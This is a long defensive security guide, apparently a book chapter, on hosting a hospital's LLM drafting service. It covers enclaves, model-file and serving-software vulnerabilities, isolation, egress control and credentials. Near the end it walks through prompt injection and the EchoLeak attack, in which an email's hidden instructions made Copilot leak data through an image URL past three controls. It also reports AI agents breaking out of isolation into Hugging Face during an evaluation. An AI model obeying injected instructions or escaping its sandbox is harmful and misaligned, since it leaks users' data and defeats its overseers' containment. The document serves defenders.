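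The check comes from an algorithm that Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose the enclave asks for the product of *A* and *B*, and the GPU returns *C*. The enclave picks a random column of numbers, *s*, and tests whether *Cs* = *A*(*Bs*). If *C* is correct, the two sides always agree. For example, with semicolons between rows, let *A* = [1 2; 3 4] and *B* = [5 6; 7 8]. The correct product is [19 22; 43 50], but the GPU returns [19 22; 43 51]. With *s* = (1, 2), the enclave calculates

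- *Bs* = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23);
- *A*(*Bs*) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143);
- *Cs* = (19 + 44, 43 + 102) = (63, 145).

The last two results differ, so the enclave rejects the answer. It would have missed this error only if the second number in *s* had been 0. If it draws each number from 0 to 9, that happens one time in ten, and two independent checks both miss the error one time in a hundred. In general, a check misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of values that each entry of *s* can take. Slalom rounds everything to whole numbers and calculates modulo the prime 2²⁴ − 3, so *m* can be as large as 16,777,213.

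For *n* × *n* matrices, the check takes 3*n*² multiplications, while calculating the product the usual way takes *n*³. The check needs more multiplications in the 2 × 2 example (12 rather than 8), but about 2,700 times fewer at *n* = 8,192.

But when a network handles a single input, each layer multiplies one row of numbers, *x*, by a fixed table of weights, *W*. This takes only *n*² multiplications, so the check as described would save nothing. Slalom therefore chooses *s* in advance, keeps it secret from the GPU and stores *Ws*. When the GPU returns a row *y*, the enclave tests whether *y* · *s* = *x* · (*Ws*). For a table with 8,192 rows and columns, that takes 16,384 multiplications instead of 67 million. The enclave also no longer has to hold the weights, which cuts the memory needed for VGG16 from 550 MB to 36 MB, small enough to fit in the protected space.

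To hide the input as well, the enclave generates random numbers *r* and calculates *rW* in advance. It then sends *x* + *r* to the GPU, which returns (*x* + *r*)*W*. This equals *xW* + *rW*, so the enclave subtracts *rW* to get *xW*. Because the enclave uses each *r* only once, the numbers it sends to the GPU look random. Calculating *rW* takes as much work as the layer itself, so the method suits a service with quiet periods when the enclave can do that work.

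Compared with running everything in the enclave, Slalom processed 6 to 20 times as many images when it only checked the results, and 4 to 11 times as many when it also hid the inputs. An unprotected GPU was at least 50 times as fast as the enclave. Slalom lets the provider see the weights, and it would be hard to adapt to a language model. A language model compares tokens by multiplying values that all come from the user's text, so the enclave can't prepare for the multiplication in advance.

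*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) moves the protection into the accelerator. Each accelerator has its own private key, and users encrypt their inputs and weights for it. Software on the untrusted host still decides which operation comes next, but no instruction makes the accelerator output private data unencrypted. A malicious host can therefore order the wrong calculation but can't read the result. By contrast, an attacker who alters the program in an ordinary enclave can make it send out unencrypted data. To check that the calculation was right, a user can have the accelerator sign hashes of the weights, input, output and instructions.

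GuardNN's prototype slowed four image networks by at most 3.1%. It ran on a reprogrammable chip that did not support secure attestation, so it showed that the design works but not that it was ready for use. GuardNN also assumes that timing reveals nothing about the data. This assumption would be harder to justify for a language model, because a host that schedules every token can count the tokens in an answer.

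NVIDIA's commercial GPUs do less to keep the trusted computing base small. They work only alongside an enclave on the main processor, and the drivers and serving software inside that enclave have to be trustworthy too. In return, existing programs run without changes. Gu and colleagues had to work out much of the design from patents, driver code and experiments, because most of it is closed.

Sources disagree about whether NVIDIA's newest GPUs, the Blackwell generation, encrypt their own memory. The previous generation's H100 blocks outside access to its memory but does not encrypt it. Chrapek and colleagues say that Blackwell adds encryption. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, say that Blackwell works the same way as the H100, but they cite Gu and colleagues, who studied the H100. A customer who worries about someone probing the memory chips should confirm with NVIDIA whether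 Blackwell encrypts them.

### What the protection costs

Researchers measure the slowdown by serving the same model with the protection on and off. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports this comparison for a rented cloud machine, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports it for a server with eight newer GPUs. The table shows their results beside those of the other two teams.

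| Measured by | GPU | Model and workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama2-7B, various batch and input sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Several models served with vLLM, a common serving program | 13–27% |
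| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 requests at once, standard software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, up to 32 requests at once, patched software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), 32 requests at once, tuned software | About 1.5% |

Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, which they calculate by dividing the drop in speed by the slower, protected speed. The table divides the drop by the normal speed, as the other teams do.

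Confidential mode hardly slows the GPU itself. Yin and Wang found that a B300 in this mode multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. The delay comes from communication with the main processor. Asad and Grunseid measured an extra 12 microseconds for each command the processor sends to the GPU. When vLLM ran Qwen3.5-9B, it sent about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which adds up to roughly 2.2 milliseconds. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds per step, on top of the normal 4.51 milliseconds.

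Software can avoid most of this slowdown by bundling the commands. In a synthetic test, Asad and Grunseid found that protection made each step take 2.41 times as long when the processor sent every command separately, but only 1.04 times as long when it sent them as one bundle. Serving programs are also designed to copy finished tokens back while the GPU starts on the next ones, but in confidential mode these copies delay the work. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed in one test by changing a single scheduling setting.

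Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and Yin and Wang at Phala, so both teams may have an interest in showing that the performance loss is manageable. But their results are consistent with the independent ones, since both found large losses before tuning. A clinic should ask its provider for measurements on the clinic's own kind of workload. Until it has them, it could reserve 15–25% extra capacity, as Wang and colleagues advise.

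A fixed delay matters less on a slower GPU. Yin and Wang also tested the RTX Pro 6000, the card the hospital bought, and it lost about 10%, while a B300 running the same software lost about 26%. In Wang and colleagues' fixed-rate tests, the wait for the first token also grew, by 22% for Mistral-7B and 28% for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Neither delay would matter to a clinic whose drafts are ready long before anyone opens them.

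A clinic with few messages might not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues, whose work Intel supported, ran Llama2-7B entirely inside enclaves on Intel processors, which reduced throughput by 5–11%. For small batches and short inputs, a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as the processors. The processors' cost advantage disappeared as inputs grew longer, and the clinic's prompts contain long extracts from medical records.

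### Four designs compared

Large companies already use protected servers for their own assistants. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets out rules for servers that handle requests too demanding for a phone. A server may use personal data only to answer the request, must not keep any of it afterwards, even in logs, and must not ever let Apple's staff see it. Apple says it left remote shells and interactive debugging tools off these servers because they would offer a broad way around the rules (quoted in Gruber, 2024).

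Private Cloud Compute originally ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple's own data centres. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would go to Google's data centres, on machines with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Apple adds several protections of its own, which it said would arrive gradually over the summer. They include an append-only, public-style ledger of the machines in the fleet and a separate enclave that holds the attested keys and receives no outside input.

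Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service for Pixel phones. Its ordinary servers run in AMD enclaves. The model runs on Google's own accelerators (TPUs), on a hardened platform that Google considers comparable to an enclave. The phone checks a front-end server, and each server checks the ones behind it. Google's servers compare each attestation with reference values that Google holds internally. The company publishes hashes of its programs, but in the first release outside experts could not inspect the attestation evidence.

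Users' requests to Google's system pass through relays run by other companies, which hide the user's internet address. This makes it hard for an attacker who controls one server to direct a particular person's requests to it. NCC Group (2025), a security consultancy, spent 100 person-days reviewing the system, excluding the AMD enclave platform and the phone apps. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that the reviewers found a timing leak in the relay that could identify users under certain conditions. Google rated the risk low because traffic from many users would obscure the signal.

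In April 2025, Meta announced Private Processing for WhatsApp, a system designed to offer optional features such as message summaries without letting Meta read the messages. It also combines enclaves with an outside relay, and the app checks the server's measurements against a ledger that another company keeps.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic offer a design for others to build from, not a running service. They give more attention to hiding the weights from the provider because they assume the model owner and the provider are different companies.

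| Design | Where the model runs | Who checks the server | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple's chips, or Intel and NVIDIA hardware at Google | The user's device, which accepts only software that Apple has approved | The published programs, and live servers in a research mode |
| Google's Private AI Compute | TPUs on a hardened platform | The phone checks the front end, and Google's servers check one another | Hashes of the programs, and a summary of the outside review |
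| WhatsApp's Private Processing | Enclaves with confidential GPUs | The app, using an outside ledger | The ledger, and the programs that Meta releases to researchers |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's plan | Any suitable enclave and accelerator | The customer, and the model owner's key server | The source code and a reproducible build, if the parties choose to publish them |

In the three running services, the company that writes the software also decides which version to approve. Publishing each version makes a bad one hard to hide, but does not stop the company from approving it. For stronger protection, the clinic could negotiate to keep its own list of approved hashes, so that a new version receives no prompts until someone working for the clinic has examined it.

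The promise to keep no data may also become harder to maintain. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that Google intends to add server-side memory so that an assistant can remember things across devices. Storing data after a request ends requires keys that also persist, a retention period, and a way to delete the data.

### How much has to work correctly

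Critics object that today's enclaves contain too much software. SGX protects a single program and a small library that stands in for an operating system. Intel's newer TDX protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and services. Chrapek and colleagues point out that all of this software becomes part of the trusted computing base, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic raise the same concern.

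The counterargument is that the smaller enclaves are much harder to use. When Chrapek and colleagues spread a model over two processors, SGX added up to 230% overhead, while TDX added 12% to 24%. NVIDIA's GPUs also require an enclave that holds a whole virtual machine. Engineers can still remove everything the model does not need, such as unused libraries and open network ports. Apple goes further by counting every component as part of the trusted computing base, including the firmware and the host's operating system outside the enclave, and applying the same access and publication rules to all of it.

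This makes mistakes easier to find, but a large base still contains more of them than a small one. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that one of its researchers, Drinor, received $150,000 for finding a path traversal flaw in Private Cloud Compute's software. Such a flaw can lead a program to files outside the folder it is supposed to use. An attestation identifies the running code, so a server with this flaw would still have passed as genuine. Flaws in the serving software that loads and runs the model work the same way inside an enclave as outside.

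Attestation may not cover some parts at all. Yin and Wang found that on servers where several B300 GPUs work together, a customer could not verify the program that manages the connections between GPUs, or the routes it had set up. A clinic whose model fits on one GPU avoids this problem.

### Attacks on the hardware

An enclave's security depends on the chip that enforces it. Gu and colleagues cite a dozen papers on security flaws in AMD's and Intel's enclaves, half of them from 2025 or 2026. Some attacks use side channels, inferring secrets from indirect signs such as timing or patterns of memory access. Manufacturers can fix many such flaws with firmware updates, so the clinic's software should reject a machine whose attestation shows old firmware.

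Physical attacks are harder to fix. Researchers have placed small devices between a server's processor and its memory to observe or alter the traffic. TEE.fail, an attack of this kind published in October 2025, recovered attestation keys from Intel servers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic had listed the theft of such a key among the risks of any confidential service. Someone who has the key can run any program on an unprotected machine and sign a report that identifies it as the approved program in a genuine enclave. The clinic would check the report, find nothing wrong and send prompts that the attacker could decrypt.

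Enclave designers often exclude these attacks from what they promise to prevent, but they don't all exclude the same ones. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for attesting properties of large models, excludes attacks that use a device on the memory connection and attacks that swap GPUs. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's threat model covers an attacker who removes and reattaches a GPU but excludes more sophisticated attacks, such as opening the chip's package. These exclusions matter to the clinic because the people with physical access to the machine work for the provider, and the enclave was supposed to remove the need to trust them.

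Apple's main defence is to avoid relying on one manufacturer. At Google's data centres, the attestation for any component that could leak user data must rest on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a key stolen from one vendor's chip is not enough to forge it. The ledger of machines makes it harder to substitute another machine. Google also relies on guards and locked data centres, and on relays that make it hard to target a particular user.

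These measures do not restore the original promise, but the enclave is still useful. Without it, any administrator with remote access could read the clinic's prompts, whereas reading them from inside the enclave requires either an unpatched flaw or both physical access and considerable skill. The clinic should therefore use the enclave and choose a provider whose physical security it has reason to trust.

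### What an enclave does for the drafts

Even a perfect enclave would not make a draft more accurate. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) describes attacks that work through a model's inputs or its training data. The enclave decrypts any hidden instructions in a patient's message and passes them to the model like any other text. It also protects weights trained on poisoned data just as it would protect good ones.

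Attestation offers some protection against tampering. If the measurements cover the weights file, the clinic knows that the model writing today's drafts is the one it tested, and that the provider has not replaced it with a cheaper one, so the results of the clinic's trial still apply. But a clinician still has to review each draft, and the database still has to limit each lookup, as they would without an enclave.

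Encrypting the prompts also hides them from the provider's security staff, who might otherwise spot an attack or investigate a bad draft. The clinic therefore has to keep its own short-lived log, recording prompts before it encrypts them and answers after it decrypts them. The provider can still switch the service off at any time, so the clinic also needs a fallback like the hospital's.

The hospital could turn on confidential mode on its own cards. The cards are mostly idle, so the loss of speed would hardly matter, and the mode would keep the model server's administrators from reading prompts in memory. However, the same administrators run the drafting server, which holds the same text unencrypted, and the engineers would have to approve new measurements after every driver update. The hospital leaves the mode off until it can put both servers in enclaves or assign them separate administrators.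 The clinic requires confidential mode in its contract.

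## Isolating the software that loads and serves the model

A hardware enclave protects a model and its prompts from the people who run the machine. The hospital also has to protect its other machines from the software that loads and serves the model, which is large, changes often and comes mostly from third parties. Its engineers assume that an attacker will eventually take over some part of that software. Starting with the weights file and working outward, they ask what code each part could run and what an attacker could reach from there.

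### The weights file

Weights are only numbers, but some weights files also contain instructions. Pickle, the Python language's own format for saving data, stores a list of steps for rebuilding the data, and Python carries out those steps when it loads the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that a step can call almost any function installed on the machine. Legitimate files use this to rebuild tables of weights, but a malicious file can run operating-system commands before the model answers any questions. Researchers have found pickle files on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, that stole passwords or gave an outsider remote control.

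Hugging Face created the Safetensors format to avoid this. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a file consists of a header of at most 100 MB, which describes the tables of weights, followed by the raw numbers. The loader uses the header to find each table's bytes and reads them as numbers. It does not execute any instructions from the file. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes the format as carrying no risk of code execution, and adds that the header limit stops a malformed file from exhausting memory. The loader could still contain a bug, but it is simple enough to check thoroughly, and Kellas and colleagues report that independent auditors have done so.

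Pickle is still common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories (a model's page and its files) with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the decline, because the second count covered only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, while the first included older ones. Repositories also often keep the pickle file after someone converts the model to another format. A hospital choosing a new language model can probably avoid pickle, but one that wants an older image model may find only pickle files.

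Restricted loaders try to make pickle safe by allowing only functions on an approved list. The one in PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning library, failed to load at least one model in 15.4% of the pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues sampled. Some other libraries disable it so that their models will load. PyTorch's restricted loader has also had serious flaws. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source software vulnerabilities, reports that a malicious file could run code through the loader in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) describes another flaw, in versions before 2.10.0, that could corrupt memory and possibly run code.

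Scanners inspect a model file before anyone loads it. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Their own scanner caught all 92 malicious files in a benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. If one model in a thousand were malicious, this scanner would still raise about seven false alarms for every real one. It could also miss as many as 3% of similar malicious files and still plausibly catch all 92 in the benchmark, and attackers will design new files to get past it.

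The hospital therefore accepts only Safetensors files, though the format doesn't protect against poisoned weights. If the hospital ever needs an old pickle model, an engineer will convert it on a disposable machine with no network connection and copy out only the weights. The engineers also record the hash of the file they tested so that the server can refuse any other file.

### Serving software

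The weights usually come in a folder with settings, text templates and sometimes Python code. Serving software reads all of these, and several recent flaws in it let an attacker take over the server with a malicious folder, even when the weights contained only numbers.

The serving program vLLM has a setting that controls whether it runs code supplied with a model. OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) reports that some versions ran such code at start-up even when the setting disallowed it. LMDeploy, a similar program, had the equivalent setting fixed to allow such code, and no patch was available when INCIBE's *CVE-2026-46517* (2026) appeared in June. Another vLLM safeguard used a type of check that Python leaves out in its optimized mode, according to *CVE-2026-41523* in the US National Vulnerability Database. A team that tested vLLM in normal mode and ran it in optimized mode would have lost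 the protection without changing any code.

A flaw in SGLang, also a serving program, matters most for the choice of format because it involved GGUF, which Qin and colleagues class with Safetensors as a format that holds data rather than code. A GGUF file can include a text template that arranges messages before the model reads them. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, warned in April 2026 that SGLang's document-ranking feature processed this template without restricting what it could do, so a malicious template could run code on the server. SGLang's maintainers did not respond to CERT/CC. *CVE-2026-5760*, from the cloud security company Wiz, lists versions before 0.5.11 as affected. The hospital's engineers therefore read the template as carefully as they would a program.

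Attackers can exploit other flaws without a malicious model. GitLab rates the severity of one flaw in vLLM at 9.8 out of 10, though it affects only servers that run a video model. A security notice from NixOS, a Linux distribution, describes a way to use vLLM's interface without the API key, the password that programs send with each request. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) covers a flaw in llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. Anyone who could reach llama.cpp's remote-computing server could crash the server or run code on it.

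| Software | Affected versions | What an attacker could do | What the attack requires | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 0.10.1 to before 0.14.0 | Run code when the server starts | A malicious model folder | OSV |
| vLLM | Before 0.22.0 | Run code on the server | A malicious model, and Python's optimized mode | NVD |
| vLLM | 0.8.3 to before 0.14.1 | Severely compromise the server | A server that runs a video model | GitLab |
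| vLLM | 0.3.0 to before 0.22.0 | Use the model without the API key | A network route to the server | NixOS |
| SGLang | Before 0.5.11 | Run code on the server | A malicious model file, and a request to rank documents | Wiz |
| LMDeploy | 0.12.3 and earlier | Run code on the server | A malicious model folder | INCIBE |
| llama.cpp | Builds b11450 to before b12658 | Crash the server or run code | A network route to the remote-computing server | ThreatRoundup |

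A patient who can only write a message through the portal could not have used any of these flaws against the hospital. Four of them require someone to install a malicious model, and the hospital vets its models. Two require a network route that the hospital's firewall blocks. The hospital also has no video model, which rules out attacks that need one. But this list covers only one year, and nobody can predict the next flaw. The hospital runs vLLM 0.22.0 or later and tests each security fix on a spare machine before installing it.

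### The driver and the container tools

Many teams run serving software in a container, which gives a program its own view of the machine's files, network and other programs. The container still uses the host's kernel and, if it needs an accelerator, the host's driver. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit connects the container to that driver. The toolkit needs high privileges on the host because it prepares the container from outside.

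The toolkit has had three serious flaws in about two years. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes one from 2024, which version 1.16.2 fixed. In 2025, a subtle misconfiguration let a malicious container gain full administrator access to its host, according to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*. It affected versions up to 1.17.7 of the toolkit and up to 25.3.0 of the GPU Operator, which manages NVIDIA's software across a cluster (Positive Technologies, *PT-2025-29902*, 2025). Versions 1.17.8 and 25.3.1 fixed it.

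The third flaw became public on 1 July 2026. An attacker could change something after the toolkit checked it but before the toolkit used it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* warns that this might let an attacker run code, gain privileges and tamper with data. The flaw affects toolkit versions up to 1.19.0, and version 1.19.1 fixes it. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) adds that the flaw affects the GPU Operator up to version 26.3.1.

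Wiz's researchers concluded from the 2025 flaw that nobody should rely on containers alone. SC Media quotes their advice to "assume a vulnerability" and add at least one strong barrier, such as virtualization. Wiz sells cloud security, but the 2026 flaw supports its advice. The danger is greatest for cloud providers, where code that escapes one customer's container can reach another customer's data. On a server that does only one job, an attacker who escapes the container has less to steal.

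### Process, container, virtual machine or separate computer

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor isolates it from the host and from other virtual machines. A lightweight virtual machine leaves out most of the simulated devices to start faster. Amazon built Firecracker, which runs lightweight virtual machines, to start each one in about 125 milliseconds and use less than 5 MB of memory beyond what the guest system needs. The table gives rough figures for software that does not use an accelerator.

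| Isolation | What it shares with the host | Extra start-up time | Extra memory | When it suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | Kernel and drivers, and usually files and network | Milliseconds | Almost none | The host holds nothing that the program may not see |
| Container | Kernel and drivers | Usually under a second | A few megabytes, plus its own copies of libraries | All the programs on the host belong to people who trust one another |
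| Lightweight virtual machine | Hypervisor and physical hardware | From about 0.1 seconds to a few seconds | Tens to hundreds of megabytes for its own operating system | The code comes from outside, or a model wrote it |
| Separate computer | Network, and often administrators | Minutes | A whole machine | A takeover must not reach anything else, even through a flaw in the hypervisor |

For a model server, loading the weights takes longer than starting a virtual machine. A drive that reads 5 GB per second needs 7 seconds to load 35 GB of weights and 28 seconds to load 140 GB. The hospital starts its server once a night, so it would not notice another second or two. That delay would matter to a service that starts thousands of fresh environments an hour, one for each piece of model-written code.

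If the virtual machine uses an accelerator, the host normally has to reserve all of the machine's memory in advance, because the accelerator may write to any part of it by direct memory access. The host must also switch on the unit that confines the accelerator to that memory. The benefit is that the accelerator's driver runs inside the virtual machine. An attacker who exploits a driver flaw then controls that machine's kernel, but still has to break through the hypervisor to reach the host.

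Ben Sasson and Riancho also suggest gVisor, a compromise between a container and a virtual machine. It intercepts a program's requests to the kernel and handles most of them itself, so fewer reach the host's kernel. For accelerators, though, it passes approved requests to the host's driver, so a malicious program could still exploit flaws in the code that handles them.

The hospital already has a separate computer for its model. The engineers run the serving software in a virtual machine on that computer. The host can monitor the virtual machine with tools that an intruder inside it cannot switch off, and can replace the whole virtual machine with a clean copy every night. Further isolation on that computer cannot hide the prompts from an intruder in the serving software, because the software has to read them. The engineers give both GPUs directly to the virtual machine and run vLLM there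 without containers, so they don't have to install NVIDIA's Container Toolkit.

### What stays behind in an accelerator

Two programs that use the same accelerator one after the other can leak data even if neither breaks out of its isolation. In January 2024, Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed a flaw called LeftoverLocals. A GPU keeps intermediate results in small areas of fast memory. Some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear those areas between programs, so a program could read what the previous one had left. On one AMD card, a 7-billion-parameter language model leaked about 181 MB per query, and the researchers used leaked data to reconstruct another user's conversation with a chatbot.

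The researchers did not find the flaw in NVIDIA's GPUs. Apple fixed it in its M3 and A17 chips, and Qualcomm and Imagination released fixes for some of their products. AMD announced a mode that clears this memory and stops programs from running side by side on the GPU. Administrators have to turn it on, so an organisation with AMD cards should check the setting as well as the driver version. Older phones and laptops that never received a fix can still leak data.

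This kind of fix does not separate two patients' requests when both go through the same serving program, so the hospital still relies on vLLM to keep them separate.

### Dividing an accelerator between users

The radiology department still wants to use the hospital's idle GPUs. NVIDIA hardware allows four arrangements, which differ in how much the hospital would have to trust radiology's software.

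The cheapest way to share a GPU is time-slicing, in which programs take turns on the card. Each program has its own memory addresses, but nothing limits how much memory it takes, so one program can leave too little for another. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service makes better use of the card by letting programs run at the same time. It can cap each program's share, but a serious fault in one program can stop the others. Both suit programs from one team that can access the same data anyway.

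Multi-Instance GPU divides the card in hardware. Each partition gets its own memory, cache and arithmetic units, so one user's load barely affects another user, and a fault usually stays within its partition. The partitions still share the card's firmware and its connection to the main processor. Partitions used from containers also share the host's driver.

The hospital's 96 GB cards can be split into two partitions of 48 GB or four of 24 GB. Qwen3.6-27B needs 71 GB at 16 bits, so it would not fit in either. With 4-bit weights it would need about 31 GB and would fit in a 48 GB partition, but the hospital would first have to repeat its trial with that version.

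Giving each user a whole card provides the strongest separation, and a reset between users clears anything the previous user left on the card. The hospital chooses this arrangement. If it picks the smaller model after the trial, radiology can have the second card in its own virtual machine, and drafting will no longer have a spare. If it picks the larger model, drafting needs both cards and radiology has to buy its own.

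### Outgoing traffic

The hospital's firewall already refuses every outgoing connection that nobody has explicitly allowed, a policy called default deny. A firewall that blocked only known dangerous addresses could not stop an attacker who used a new one. Ordinary server software makes outgoing connections to look up internet names, check the time, download updates and, often, report usage statistics. The engineers have to replace or switch off each of these. The virtual machine takes its clock from the host, administrators bring in the updates, and the server has no access to name lookups because the names can carry data out of the building.

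Isolation can fail even when specialists set it up. The independent evaluator METR reported that OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, when they were supposed to be isolated for a cybersecurity evaluation. The hospital's engineers therefore never let the model server contact Hugging Face or any other download site. A separate staging machine with no patient data downloads the files, and an engineer checks them before copying them to the server.

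Suppose the engineers had allowed the server to contact a well-known code-sharing site so that it could update itself. Anyone can open an account there, so an intruder could upload patients' records to their own account, and the firewall would allow the upload because the site is approved. Every service the server may contact extends the hospital's boundary, because the hospital then depends on what that service lets its users do and on how well its owners protect it.

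A gateway that an organisation installs for security can also add risk. Many companies send all their requests to outside models through one such program, which can log them and limit spending. In October, Palmer (2026) reported two serious flaws in LiteLLM, a popular gateway, in *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*. A gateway usually holds the keys to the company's accounts with every provider. Zhou and colleagues class such intermediaries with the provider itself, since both can see every prompt and answer. The small clinic that rents its model should therefore encrypt its prompts before they reach any gateway, or treat the gateway as one more program that can read medical records.

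### Credentials

An intruder can use any password or key stored on a machine they control. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that people install on their own computers, where this problem is worst. The code that builds prompts, interprets the model's output, runs tools and opens connections runs with the user's privileges, so a fault in any of these parts can expose the user's files and stored passwords. Credentials also leak by accident, when a program writes them to a log or sends them to the wrong address.

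Zhang and colleagues collected 446 published security advisories for one such agent, OpenClaw, and wrote rules for finding similar flaws automatically. On advisories held out for testing, the rules raised one code-checking tool's detection rate from 21.7% to 66.8% and another's from 13.8% to 75.1%. One tool still missed about a third of the flaws and the other about a quarter, and a person had to sort through the many warnings the rules produced on live code. Checking the code is worthwhile, but the hospital can't count on it to find every flaw, so it also has to limit what a flaw would expose.

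The model server needs no credentials for other systems, but the drafting software needs access to the records database. In the original plan it had a standing account with a password. If the hospital changed that password every 90 days, a thief who obtained it could look up patients for up to three months.

The engineers replace the password with short-lived tokens. A small program, the token issuer, runs in the clinical zone on a different server from the drafting software and holds the only lasting credential. When a message arrives, the portal's filter gives it a number. The drafting software sends that number to the issuer, which looks up who wrote the message and returns a token that works only for that patient's record. The token expires after five minutes, so one that ends up in a log is useless by the time most people could read it. The same token limits any tool call the model makes.

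Short-lived tokens protect against theft, but an intruder who controlled the drafting software could keep requesting new ones. The issuer therefore refuses requests for messages that already have a draft and issues at most three tokens per message. With these limits, the intruder could read only the records of patients who wrote in during the attack, up to about 400 a day.

### The hospital's configuration

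The engineers write the settings down in words, so that someone who does not know the software can compare them with the real system:

- **Weights:** Safetensors files only. The server refuses any file whose hash is not on the list of tested models.
- **Model folder:** no program code. The setting that would allow it stays off, and an engineer has read the text template.
- **Serving software:** vLLM 0.22.0 or later, run from a read-only disk by an account without administrator rights.
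- **Virtual machine:** one on a dedicated server, holding both cards, with direct memory access confined to its own memory. The host replaces it with a clean copy every night and resets the cards.
- **Incoming connections:** from the drafting server only, which must also present a key.
- **Outgoing connections:** none, including name lookups. The drafting software writes the logs, so the model server does not have to send any.
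- **Credentials:** on the model server, only the key that identifies the drafting server. The drafting software gets five-minute tokens for one patient at a time.
- **Updates:** from the staging machine, after an engineer has tested them.

A key for incoming connections is useful even when the firewall admits only one machine, because it would help if someone misconfigured the firewall. The firewall rule is also needed because the key check can fail. It would have kept other machines from exploiting the vLLM flaw that let callers skip the key.

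### Signs of a leak

Because the configuration allows so little, unusual activity is easy to spot. A correctly configured model server never tries to open an outgoing connection, so engineers should investigate even a single blocked attempt. The cause may be a library checking for updates after an administrator installed a new version. The engineers should still find out which library it is and switch the check off, so that they don't get used to ignoring blocked attempts and miss a malicious one.

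A day's drafts come to less than a megabyte of text, so the host raises an alarm if the model server sends more than 5 MB in a day. It also raises one if a program other than vLLM starts, if a file on the read-only disk changes, or if the cards are busy when no draft is in progress. Repeated crashes need attention too, because attacks that corrupt memory often crash a program several times before they succeed.

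Outside the server, the engineers monitor the token issuer. A request for a message that does not exist, or for one that already has a draft, suggests that somebody is using the drafting software to explore the records. The engineers also leave a decoy password in a file on the model server. The password grants no access and no legitimate program would use it, so any login attempt with it shows that someone has read the server's files.

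None of these alarms would catch an intruder who hid one patient's details in another patient's draft, a few words at a time. The traffic would look normal, and the firewall would let the draft through. The clinician who opened it might notice a sentence that did not belong, but only if they were still reading the drafts closely.

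## Limiting what untrusted text can make the component do

An outsider can misuse the hospital's component without breaking into any server. The portal is designed to pass each patient's message to the model, and if the model follows an instruction in that message, every program that handled it has worked as its developers intended.

The weakness arises because a language model takes in all text as one sequence of tokens. Zhou and colleagues point out that no syntax separates the instructions from the data. Databases had a similar problem when programs pasted a user's text straight into a query, because the text could change what the query did. Programmers fixed this by sending the query and the text separately, but they can't do that here because a language model has only one input. Training can make a model favour the hospital's instructions over a stranger's, but the model still has to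 infer from the text which is which.

Prompt injection therefore turns the component into a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. The model produces a tool call with no reliable record of whose words led to it, and the drafting software carries out the call with the hospital's permissions. Tymshare's user had to know the name of the billing file, but a request in ordinary English may be enough to misuse a model.

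### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak an organisation's confidential data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack, which required no account at the organisation and no click from the victim. When the victim later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files. Instructions in the email led Copilot to put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The program that displayed the answer fetched the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker.

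Microsoft had three controls against this kind of attack. A classifier looked for prompt injections in incoming text, but the attacker's email read like a normal business request. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved addresses, but an approved Microsoft service would fetch pages from other addresses on request.

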